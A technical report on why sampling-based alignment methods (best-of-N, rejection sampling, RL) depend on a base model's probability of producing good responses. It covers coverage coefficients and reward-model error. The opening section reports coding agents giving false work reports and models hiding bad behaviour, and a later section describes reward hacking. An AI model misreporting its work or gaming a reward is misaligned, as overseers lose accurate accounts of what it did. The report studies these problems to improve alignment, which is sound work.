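# How a base model's probability of good responses limits alignment by sampling

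## Why rare good responses are expensive to find

A language model is a program that continues text. It responds to a prompt one small piece at a time, picking each piece at random using probabilities it learned in training. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different responses, some better than others. Many methods take advantage of this by generating multiple responses, keeping the good ones, and sometimes training the model further on those. Developers use these methods to make models better at mathematics and programming, and also for alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend.

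Methods that align a model by sampling work only if the model they start from sometimes produces a good response. This report calls that starting model the base model, whether it has only learned to predict large amounts of text or has already had further training. Its base probability, p, is the chance that one response drawn from it for a given prompt is good. A few draws are enough when p is one half, but the same methods need millions of draws for a single prompt when p is one in a million.

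When a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, makes a mistake, a good final report would disclose it without anyone asking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that reported a fix for missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the user complained, and found that its routine discarded every database command. The researchers compared 435 work reports with the agents' own records and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

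Lack of ability is only part of the problem. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. That gap was measured with planted mistakes. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and attributed them to the user, the models caught only about 4% to 11%, so some of the failure may be ignorance. Asking models to confess also helps. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes models that hide bad behaviour in the main answer but acknowledge it in a requested confession. These results don't give a value of p for unprompted admission, which would require many samples from the same prompt, but they make it plausible that p is sometimes small for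 a behaviour well within a model's abilities.

### From tokens to the base probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a prompt x, a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T, and a base model π_ref:

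π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Base models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the response gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has probability one half, the response has probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. An ordinary, sensible response of that length is about this improbable, but that isn't a problem because hardly anyone needs one exact string.

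The quantity that matters is a sum over every response that counts as good:

p = Σ π_ref(y | x), over all good responses y

An agent can disclose a failed test in thousands of wordings, at the top of its report or at the end, and each wording adds a little to p. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the simpler example of a coin toss, where a model may put some probability on "heads" and some on a full sentence with the same meaning. The paper also raises the question of where "probably heads" belongs. Similarly, a report that mentions possible remaining issues may or may not count as admitting a known failure, and p depends on how we classify it.

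When the text is free-form, nobody can list all the good responses and add up their probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead write this sum, p, as an average. Each response gets the value 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it does not, and p is the mean of that value over the model's output distribution. The fraction of sampled responses with the property is an estimate of p.

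### Three ways to use the draws

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that draws N independent responses from the base model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. The scores come from a reward model, typically a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Reward models measure quality imperfectly, and their errors put a separate limit on what best-of-N can achieve. Some tasks allow an exact checker instead, such as a proof checker for formal mathematics.

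In rejection sampling, the developer draws responses to many prompts, keeps the top-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. According to Lambert, successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. If the probability of a good response is one in a thousand, 30 draws contain one about 3% of the time. If the procedure keeps the best response to each prompt, the model learns to imitate the best of 30 bad responses for the other 97% of prompts.

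Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle many times. The model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model or checker scores the answers, and a small update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The updated model produces the next batch, so p can rise during training. But p must start high enough for the desired behaviour to appear in a batch, because a behaviour that never appears earns no reward.

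An outcome reward scores only the finished response, for instance by whether the report discloses the failed test. A process reward scores the steps along the way, such as rerunning the test before writing the report. Lambert cautions that the usual labels for process rewards record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily mean that the response is likely to end well.

### The waiting time

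Each draw from the base model, given the same prompt and settings, independently produces a good response with probability p. Let E be the expected number of draws up to and including the first good response. The search takes at least one draw, and if that draw fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, it takes E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Because the draws are independent, the expected number of further draws is still 1/p even after a thousand failures.

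An average is a poor basis for a budget, though, since 1/p draws succeed only about 63% of the time when p is small. All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To keep that below some tolerated risk δ, N must be at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and the requirement becomes

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/p

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a good rule of thumb is three divided by p.

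| Base probability p | Expected draws | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 10 | 29 | over 99.99% |
| 10^-2 | 100 | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 2,995 | over 99.99% |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 63% |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 | about 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 10^-6 | 1 million | about 3 million | 1% |
| 10^-7 | 10 million | about 30 million | 0.1% |
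| 10^-8 | 100 million | about 300 million | 0.01% |
| 10^-9 | 1 billion | about 3 billion | 0.001% |

In this formula, the number of samples needed depends more on how rare good responses are than on how confident we want to be of finding one. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of samples by about 2.3. Making p ten times smaller multiplies it by about ten.

The probability p of a good response can easily be small, even when no single part of the response is hard. If a good response needs 50 independent choices and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.8, then p is 0.8^50, or about 1.4 × 10^-5. The first good response takes about 70,000 draws on average, and a 95% chance of getting at least one takes about 210,000. At 500 tokens per response, 210,000 draws is about 105 million tokens for one prompt. If the probability per choice rises to 0.9, about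 580 draws are enough for the same 95% chance. If it stays at 0.8 but the response needs 100 choices, about 15 billion draws are needed. In real text, an early choice changes the odds of later ones, but the same multiplication applies with conditional probabilities.

Researchers usually report the effect of repeated drawing as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard estimator: draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

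pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include no correct one. They then average over the problems in a test set. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Such averages mix problems with very different values of p, and no single p can be read off them with the waiting-time formula, which holds for one prompt at a time.

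### Finding, estimating and training

The waiting time is how long finding takes, where finding means getting one good response. One is often enough. A mathematician who wants a formal proof can throw away 200,000 failures and keep the one that the proof checker accepts. But finding requires some way to recognise the good response. For an honest work report, this may take a lot of work, since someone has to know what really went wrong.

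Estimating the probability p of a good response by plain sampling takes more draws than finding a good response. With N draws, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of about 1/√(Np) as a fraction of p. Reducing that to a tenth takes roughly 100/p draws, or 7 million in the example with 50 choices. With fewer than 1/p draws, the most likely result is no successes, which gives an estimate of zero.

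Even if every sample fails, the number of failures puts an upper bound on p, the probability of a good response. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact bound: after n failures and no successes, p is at most 1 − α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For 8,192 failures and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3.7 × 10^-4. The true value could be just under that or a billion times smaller, and the two cases call for entirely different plans. Dorman and colleagues distinguish estimation from what they call exploration, the study of the rare responses themselves. We may not be able to tell from a collection of rare responses how rare they are, because the most efficient methods for producing them work by distorting the model's probabilities.

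Training aims for a model that produces a good response reliably, on the first draw and for new prompts. If an agent gives a developer a single report and there is no checker, it helps the developer little that one of the next thousand draws would have been honest. Training has to raise p, the probability of a good response, from perhaps 10^-3 to nearly 1. One good example is seldom enough for that, so a method that finds good responses can still fail to train a model to produce them reliably.

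### What "outside the support" means

Papers often describe a response as lying outside the base model's support. In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Under that definition the description would almost never apply, because the softmax gives every token some probability, and so every finite response that the generation rules permit has some too. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability would solve every problem. But a model that picked uniformly from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 50-token answer with probability 10^-250, which is far too small for sampling to find the answer in practice.

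When people say a response is outside a model's support, they nearly always mean that it is too rare to appear in the number of samples they can draw. A model's effective support is the set of responses it produces often enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues apply this idea to whole questions. They count a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the checker. If each answer passes with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so questions with p far below 1/n will seldom be included.

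The measured support therefore depends on the number of samples. Wu and colleagues used between 256 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the comparison. A question with p = 10^-4 has a 2.5% chance of entering the support with 256 samples and an 81% chance with 16,384, with no change in the model. The support also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems cut off the least probable tokens at each step, so a response that needs one of those tokens has a probability of exactly zero under those settings. Any claim that a behaviour is outside a model's support is incomplete without the number of samples and the settings used.

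## How theory measures what the base model covers

The base probability p is all one needs when each response is simply good or bad. Often, though, a developer wants to match a whole distribution of responses, such as the answers of a stronger model or of careful human writers, some of them common and some unusual. Theorists call this distribution the target policy, π*, and compare it with the base model one response at a time. They use the density ratio, which is the target policy's probability of a response divided by the base model's:

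w(y) = π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

In N draws from the base model, a response y appears N × π_ref(y | x) times on average, which equals π*(y | x) when N is the ratio w(y). If w(y) is 500, then 500 draws from the base model produce y as often, on average, as one draw from the target policy.

### Four summaries of the ratio

Each possible response has its own ratio, and nobody can list them all, so theorists work with summaries. Averaging w over the base model's own responses is useless, because that average is always 1 as long as the base model gives some probability to everything the target policy does. Averaging over the target policy's responses gives the average coverage coefficient:

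C = Σ π*(y | x) × w(y), over all responses y

Huang and colleagues use C to bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a target policy. In their convention, the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, equals (C − 1)/2.

The uniform coverage coefficient, C_∞, is the largest value of w(y) over all responses. Huang and colleagues note that for softmax policies, such as language models, C_∞ can be exponentially large while C stays roughly constant.

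The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the natural logarithm of the ratio:

KL = Σ π*(y | x) × ln w(y), over all responses y

The logarithm tames large values. A ratio of 10 counts as 2.3 and a ratio of a million as only 13.8.

The coverage profile keeps more detail than any single average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for each N as the share of the target policy's responses whose ratio is at least N:

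Cov_N = probability that w(y) ≥ N, when y comes from π*

Their definition also averages over prompts. Smaller values are better for all four measures. If the base model equals the target policy, both coefficients are 1, the KL divergence is 0, and Cov_N is 0 for every N above 1. In general, exp(KL) ≤ C ≤ C_∞. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, also gives Cov_N ≤ C/N.

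### Concentrability in reinforcement learning from fixed data

The coefficients predate language models and come from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, and cannot try anything new. The algorithm usually fits a function that predicts future reward. This function is accurate on average over the record, but a new policy may often lead to situations that are rare in the record, where the predictions may be poor.

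Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, derived guarantees based on average squared error, which most fitting methods minimise. Using an error measured on the data to bound the error under a new policy requires bounding a density ratio. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, called the bounded quantity concentrability and tracked it over many future steps. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler coefficient, the smallest C such that no policy can reach any situation and action with more than C times its probability in the data. The number of data points their guarantees require grows in proportion to C.

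Requiring the record to cover every policy is a strong condition. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a slot machine with a good arm and a bad arm. Suppose 99.9% of the pulls in the record are of the good arm. Learning to pull it should be easy, yet the policy that always pulls the bad arm has a ratio of 1,000, so the old coefficient must be at least that large. Later work therefore bounds the ratio for the target policy alone. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this single-policy concentrability, and in the slot-machine example it is about 1.001. C_∞ is the same quantity with the base model in place of the record. The average coefficient also has a precursor, the expected squared density ratio that Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári used in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and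 Value Iteration* to bound the loss in performance.

### Why the coefficients reduce to 1/p

These measures connect to the waiting time through one particular target policy. Take the base model, throw away every bad response, and rescale the probabilities of the good ones so that they add up to one. The good responses had total probability p, so the rescaling divides each of them by p:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / p for a good response, and 0 for a bad one

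The density ratio is then 1/p for every response the target policy can give. Because the ratio is constant, its average and maximum are both 1/p, so C = C_∞ = 1/p. Its logarithm is also constant, so KL = ln(1/p). The coverage profile is 100% for every N up to 1/p and zero beyond it. If the base probability is one in a million, the coefficient and the expected number of draws are both a million, and the KL divergence is 13.8.

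No other target policy that gives only good responses does better on these measures. The average of 1/w over such a policy's responses is the base model's total probability for everything the policy can give, which is at most p. The average of w is at least one divided by the average of 1/w, so C is at least 1/p. The same argument with logarithms shows that KL is at least ln(1/p).

The measures can therefore make a task look harder than it is, but not easier. If the target policy is one exact wording of a long report, the coefficient C is enormous even when half of the base model's reports are good. A large C is a problem only if we need to match that target policy.

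When coverage is averaged over many prompts, the prompts on which good responses are rare dominate the average. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines response coverage as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal response. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability 1 − ε on a random prompt if N is about the response coverage divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. For a single prompt, N depended on ε only through ln(1/ε). The larger N is needed because of prompts on which p is far below its typical value. If p is one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the average of 1/p is about 10,000, even though 20 draws are plenty for 99% of the prompts.

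### Where the measures part

The four measures can differ widely when the density ratio varies across responses. Suppose the target policy gives response A with probability 0.99 and response B with probability 0.01. The base model gives A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 10^-6, and the rest of its probability is on responses the target policy never gives. The density ratio is then 1.98 for A and 10,000 for B.

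| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_∞ | the larger of 1.98 and 10,000 | 10,000 | How many draws does an exact imitation of the target policy take? |
| C | 0.99 × 1.98 + 0.01 × 10,000 | about 102 | How much can a scorer's error grow when we move from the base model's responses to the target policy's? |
| exp(KL) | exp(0.99 × ln 1.98 + 0.01 × ln 10,000) | about 2.2 | By what factor does the base model underweight the target policy's responses, as a geometric average? |
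| Cov_100 | share of responses with ratio at least 100 | 1% | What share of the target policy's responses does a budget of about 100 draws miss? |

The uniform coefficient C_∞ is the average number of draws that classical rejection sampling needs to produce one response that follows the target policy exactly. The method draws a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability w(y)/C_∞. In this example it needs 10,000 draws per accepted response, nearly all of them to get B's 1% share right.

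The average coefficient C matters when the reward model is imperfect. If the reward model's root mean squared error on the base model's responses is e, its average error on the target policy's responses is at most √C × e. When C is 102, that average error can be about ten times e, because B is so rare in the base model's output that a large error on B barely raises e.

B has little effect on KL, which mostly reflects the factor of two on A. KL is therefore a fair summary of typical responses but is misleading for someone who needs B.

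The expected waiting time for B is a million draws, since B's base probability is 10^-6. None of the numbers above measures this. B's ratio is a hundred times smaller than the waiting time because the target policy produces B only once in a hundred draws.

### What the coverage profile says about best-of-N

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is sufficient and, in a particular sense, necessary for best-of-N to perform well. They assume an exact scorer with rewards between 0 and 1. The sufficiency result applies to any threshold M at which Cov_M is at most one half, and any small tolerance ε. If N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the target policy's by at most Cov_M + ε.

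The proof compares best-of-N with a version of rejection sampling that caps every ratio at M. Each draw is accepted with probability at least 1/(2M), so the chance that all N draws are rejected is at most ε. The accepted response behaves like one from the target policy, except for a loss of at most Cov_M on responses with large ratios. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the same N draws, so it does at least as well.

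In the example with A and B, a threshold of 2 is above A's ratio, and Cov_2 is 1%. With ε at 0.1%, 28 draws bring best-of-N within 1.1 percentage points of the target policy's expected reward. Tightening the guarantee to 0.1 points requires raising the threshold past 10,000, which takes about 138,000 draws. The profile shows this tradeoff between draws and quality, which a single coefficient can't show.

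To show that coverage is necessary, Chen and colleagues prove that for any base model, target policy and N of at least 2, best-of-N falls short of the target policy by at least half of Cov_2N on some reward function. This function gives reward 1 to responses whose ratio is at least 2N and 0 to all others. N draws from the base model are at most half as likely to include a response with reward 1 as a single draw from the target policy is to be one.

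A poor profile proves that best-of-N will fail for some reward function, but not necessarily for the one in the task at hand. If A and B are both acceptable, missing B does no harm, and best-of-N finds a good response in two draws on average. It fails under a reward function that rewards only B. A poor profile does prove failure on the task when the target policy is the base model conditioned on a good response, because every good response then has the same ratio and the reward function in the proof is the one that rewards good responses.

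Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. In the experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), however, models with no measurable initial probability of the desired behaviour failed to learn it from sparse rewards.

### From training loss to a sampling budget

Pre-training optimises cross-entropy rather than coverage. It minimises the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the training text. If the target policy is the distribution behind that text, the cross-entropy of a whole response is the KL divergence plus a constant that measures how unpredictable the text is. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

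Chen and colleagues turn KL into a bound on the coverage profile, for N greater than e:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

This bound also works because an average limits how often large values occur. If many responses had a ratio above N, the average log ratio would also be large. The e makes up for responses with ratios below 1, whose logarithms are negative. In the example, KL is 0.77, so the bound on Cov_100 is about 21%, while the true value is 1%.

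To push the bound below a tolerated shortfall ε, we need a budget of roughly

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

This assumes that the training distribution produces good responses with reasonable probability. But KL adds up over tokens. Suppose KL is 0.01 per token and the tolerated shortfall is 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens, KL is 1 and the budget is e^10, or about 22,000 draws. For 1,000 tokens, KL is 10 and the budget is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43 draws.

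Chen and colleagues prove that the bound on Cov_N is nearly tight for the worst pair of distributions, so no formula based on KL alone can be much better. For real pairs, Cov_N can be much smaller than the bound, because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average log ratio but count in the profile only in proportion to their probability. Best-of-N may therefore work for long responses even though the formula, taken at face value, would rule it out.

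In their simplest case, a source emits a rare symbol with probability 0.001, and a model learns the frequency from 500 examples. The rare symbol has a 61% chance of never appearing among them, in which case the model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, yet Cov_N is only 0.1% for every N of 2 or more, because the model still covers the other 99.9% of the source's output.

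### Why coverage can generalise faster than cross-entropy

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues generalizes this to maximum likelihood, which picks from a class of models the one that gives the training data the highest probability. If a candidate model gives a training example 1/N of the probability that the true distribution gives it, the candidate's log-likelihood on that example is lower by ln N. A candidate with a poor coverage profile does this on many examples, and the proof shows that it is very unlikely to make up the difference on the others. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is in the class, so maximum likelihood is very unlikely to pick such a candidate.

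The bound on Cov_N has two parts, and both shrink as the number of training examples grows. The first measures the complexity of the model class at fine resolution, divided by ln N, so it also shrinks as the sampling budget grows. The second measures complexity only at a coarse resolution of about ln N. Neither part depends explicitly on response length. For KL, by contrast, Chen and colleagues give a one-parameter family of models where response length does matter. With responses of H tokens and n training examples, any learning rule that outputs a member of the family can have a KL of at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. They describe this difference as coverage generalising faster than cross-entropy.

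For a richer class of models, the bound depends on how much the tokens vary given what came before. This amounts to a count of pivotal tokens, which in the worst case grows with length. The theorem also describes an idealised best model rather than the output of a practical training run. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each example, the paper constructs a case where a single pass over the data gives coverage that worsens with length. In the paper's analysis, rescaling the updates to a controlled size removes this dependence on length.

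### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on path-finding in small graphs, where they knew the target policy exactly. Each graph has a start, an end and eight layers of four nodes in between. In six layers, only one node leads onwards. In the other two, two nodes lead onwards, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, so there are four valid paths. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the list of connections and writes out a path.

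The target policy accepts only one of the four paths. It follows one rule about odd and even nodes in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt indicates which rule applies, but in a form too hard for the network to learn during fine-tuning. The researchers first trained the network on a balanced mixture of three kinds of graph, including these two, and then fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps on the 90–10 mixture.

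KL fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved only until the middle of the run, when the network handled both kinds of graph about equally well. Coverage then got worse as the network lowered its loss by shifting probability from the rare rule to the common one.

An idealised calculation reproduces the effect. A network that has no information about which rule applies and gives each path probability 0.5 has a KL of 0.69. Every ratio is 2, so Cov_4 is zero, and eight draws include the right path 99.6% of the time. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the network predicts single responses better, and KL drops to 0.33, the lowest possible without that information. But the ratio on the rare graphs rises to 10, which raises Cov_4 to 10%, and the success rate with eight draws falls to 95.7%, so the network is a worse starting point for repeated sampling.

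Across checkpoints, KL and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for larger N. A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24 and mixed easy graphs with a small share that the network could not learn. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, but Cov_16 did not. A class of graphs that makes up 5% of the prompts can add at most 5 percentage points to the profile, however improbable its correct paths become. The experiments used small networks on an artificial task, chosen to bring out the effect, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a large language model.

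### What the theory assumes and what one can measure

The main theorem assumes realisability, meaning that some model in the class matches the training distribution exactly. No one expects this to be strictly true of human text. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that coverage is more robust to a mismatch than KL is, but they construct a case where maximum likelihood picks a model with worse coverage than another in the class. They also assume that prompts have the same distribution in training and later use, and that training text is already divided into prompts and responses.

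For alignment, the most important assumption is that the training data cover the task. If the training distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time, and the base model's Cov_(N/10) relative to that distribution is ε, the error of best-of-N on the task is about 10ε. If only one in a million responses is correct, the multiplier is a million, and the guarantee is useless unless the coverage profile is below 10^-6. Good next-token prediction gives the model the coverage that the data already have. The theory gives no reason to expect it to make a behaviour common if people rarely wrote it down.

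The profile also treats each complete response as a separate item. In a mathematics problem, a model may reach the right answer by a route the target policy never takes. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues define an answer-level profile that compares only the probabilities of final answers. It is never larger than the full profile and can be much smaller.

Measuring any of this directly requires the target policy's probability for each response, which is unknown for human text. It is available in distillation, where the target is a teacher model whose probabilities can be computed. Cross-entropy can be estimated and gives an upper bound on KL, but the bound is very loose because it includes the natural unpredictability of the text. For choosing between checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. For each checkpoint, it counts how often each other checkpoint gives a real example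 at least N times as much probability, then picks the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. In the graph experiment, this found better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL did.

When a checker is available, researchers can measure coverage by sampling. *TailSFT* (2026) does this with pass@K at large K. Pass@K measures how easily the base model produces some good response, which is narrower than what the profile describes. If A and B both pass the checker, 20 draws include a passing response more than 99.999% of the time, and that result doesn't show that B is missing.

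## How selection by an imperfect reward limits best-of-N

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N assumes an exact scorer, and with an exact scorer, drawing more responses can only help. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and each additional response is another chance for a scoring mistake to determine which response is selected.

### The most that selection can do

A selection rule returns one of N responses drawn from the base model, such as the highest-scoring one, the most common one or the one a person likes best. Any such rule can return a response y only if y is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × π_ref(y | x). Selection therefore raises the probability of any response at most N-fold.

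The same limit applies to groups of responses. If good responses have total probability p, no selection rule can return one with probability above 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. If p is one in a million and N is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%, even for a rule that always picks a good response when one is drawn.

Best-of-N can amplify bad responses as much as good ones. If a reward model gives its top score to some rare kind of nonsense, best-of-N with 1,000 draws can make that nonsense almost 1,000 times as common as it is in the base model. N is the only setting, and increasing it raises the limit on amplification for both rare good responses and rare scoring mistakes.

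The N-fold limit keeps the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model below ln N. A slightly sharper bound is

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The right-hand side comes from ranking all possible responses by score and giving each draw its percentile u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest percentile among N draws has density N × u^(N−1). The logarithm of this density, averaged over that highest percentile, is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N.

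This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 draws and keeps growing with more draws. The limit is ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of a good response, here one half. It equals the divergence from the base model that results from conditioning it on a good response. The formula is nearly exact when responses have distinct scores and the same response rarely appears twice among the draws, as with most long text.

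### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when raising a reward model's score makes the responses worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then ran best-of-N with the smaller models and scored the winning responses with the 6-billion-parameter model.

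As N grew, the true score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the true score with the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and the base model's average score is zero. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores.

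If a score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, choosing responses with higher scores would still give higher true rewards on average, only less efficiently. As Gao and colleagues point out, a fall in true reward requires some other pattern of error. One possibility is a rare kind of response that scores far too high.

Their study didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the part about comparisons using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws. The square root of the logarithm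 fitted the peaks closely, though the plain logarithm did almost as well. Under the square-root rule, more preference data would help only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

### Why errors on rare responses hardly count

Huang and colleagues analyse the problem in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. An algorithm receives a prompt and draws complete responses from the base model. For each response, it receives the base model's probability and the reward model's score, but never the true reward. They measure the algorithm's computation by the number of responses it draws, and its performance by how far its expected true reward falls below the target policy's. The limits they prove don't cover methods that use partly written responses or the network's internals.

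They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error over the base model's responses:

ε² = Σ π_ref(y | x) × (score of y − true reward of y)², over all responses y

Each mistake by the reward model adds to ε² in proportion to how often the base model gives that response. Suppose that one in a million of the base model's work reports discloses a failed test, and that rewards run from 0 to 1. If the reward model gives every such report 0 when it deserves 1, the error adds only 10^-6 to ε². Developers who check the reward model on 10,000 reports from the base model have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the misjudged reports.

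Huang and colleagues prove that this weakness limits every algorithm in the framework. Take any algorithm, any base model and any value of C from 16 up to the largest the base model allows. There is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε², and a target policy with average coverage coefficient at most C, for which the algorithm's shortfall is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score, so the algorithm learns nothing from it. If the algorithm's choices differ a lot from the base model's, Huang and colleagues choose a true reward that makes the base model the better policy. If its choices stay close to the base model's, they choose a true reward that favours a policy further from the base model. The mean squared error stays small either way, because the largest differences between score and true reward occur on responses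 the base model seldom gives.

A very accurate reward model might have ε² = 10^-6, or a typical error of 0.001. For C = 1,000, √(Cε²) is about 0.03, so the unavoidable loss is of order 0.03 or less. For C = 10^6, √(Cε²) is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so there is no useful guarantee.

Both figures follow from how little the errors on rare responses add to the reward model's average squared error under the base model. If good responses have base probability 10^-3, the reward model can misjudge all of them by 0.03 and add only 10^-3 × 0.03², or about 10^-6, to that average. If they have base probability 10^-6, it can misjudge all of them by 1 and add about the same amount. The table gives √(Cε²) when the target policy is the base model conditioned on a good response, so C = 1/p, where p is the base probability of a good response.

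| Base probability p | ε² = 10^-6 | ε² = 10^-4 | ε² = 10^-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10^-2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10^-3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | no guarantee |
| 10^-4 | 0.1 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 10^-5 | 0.3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10^-6 | 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The guarantee is lost once p falls to about ε². For a reward model with a typical error of 0.1, ε² = 0.01, so this happens when about one response in a hundred is good.

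These are worst cases. A reward model may score rare good responses very accurately, and best-of-N then does much better than the table suggests. But a small ε² is not evidence that the reward model scores them accurately. Developers would have to test it on examples of the rare responses, which take many samples to get from the base model.

### Choosing the number of draws

For best-of-N in particular, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by two terms. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

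shortfall ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²)

It applies once N is somewhat larger than C. The term C/N is the loss from drawing too few responses, and it falls as the draws become more likely to include a response as good as the target policy's.

The term √(Nε²) accounts for error in the reward model, where ε² is the mean squared error on the base model's responses. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. The mean squared error on the responses it returns is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²).

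For C = 1,000 and ε² = 10^-6, the terms are as follows.

| Draws N | Cost of searching too little, C/N | Cost of trusting the reward model, √(Nε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

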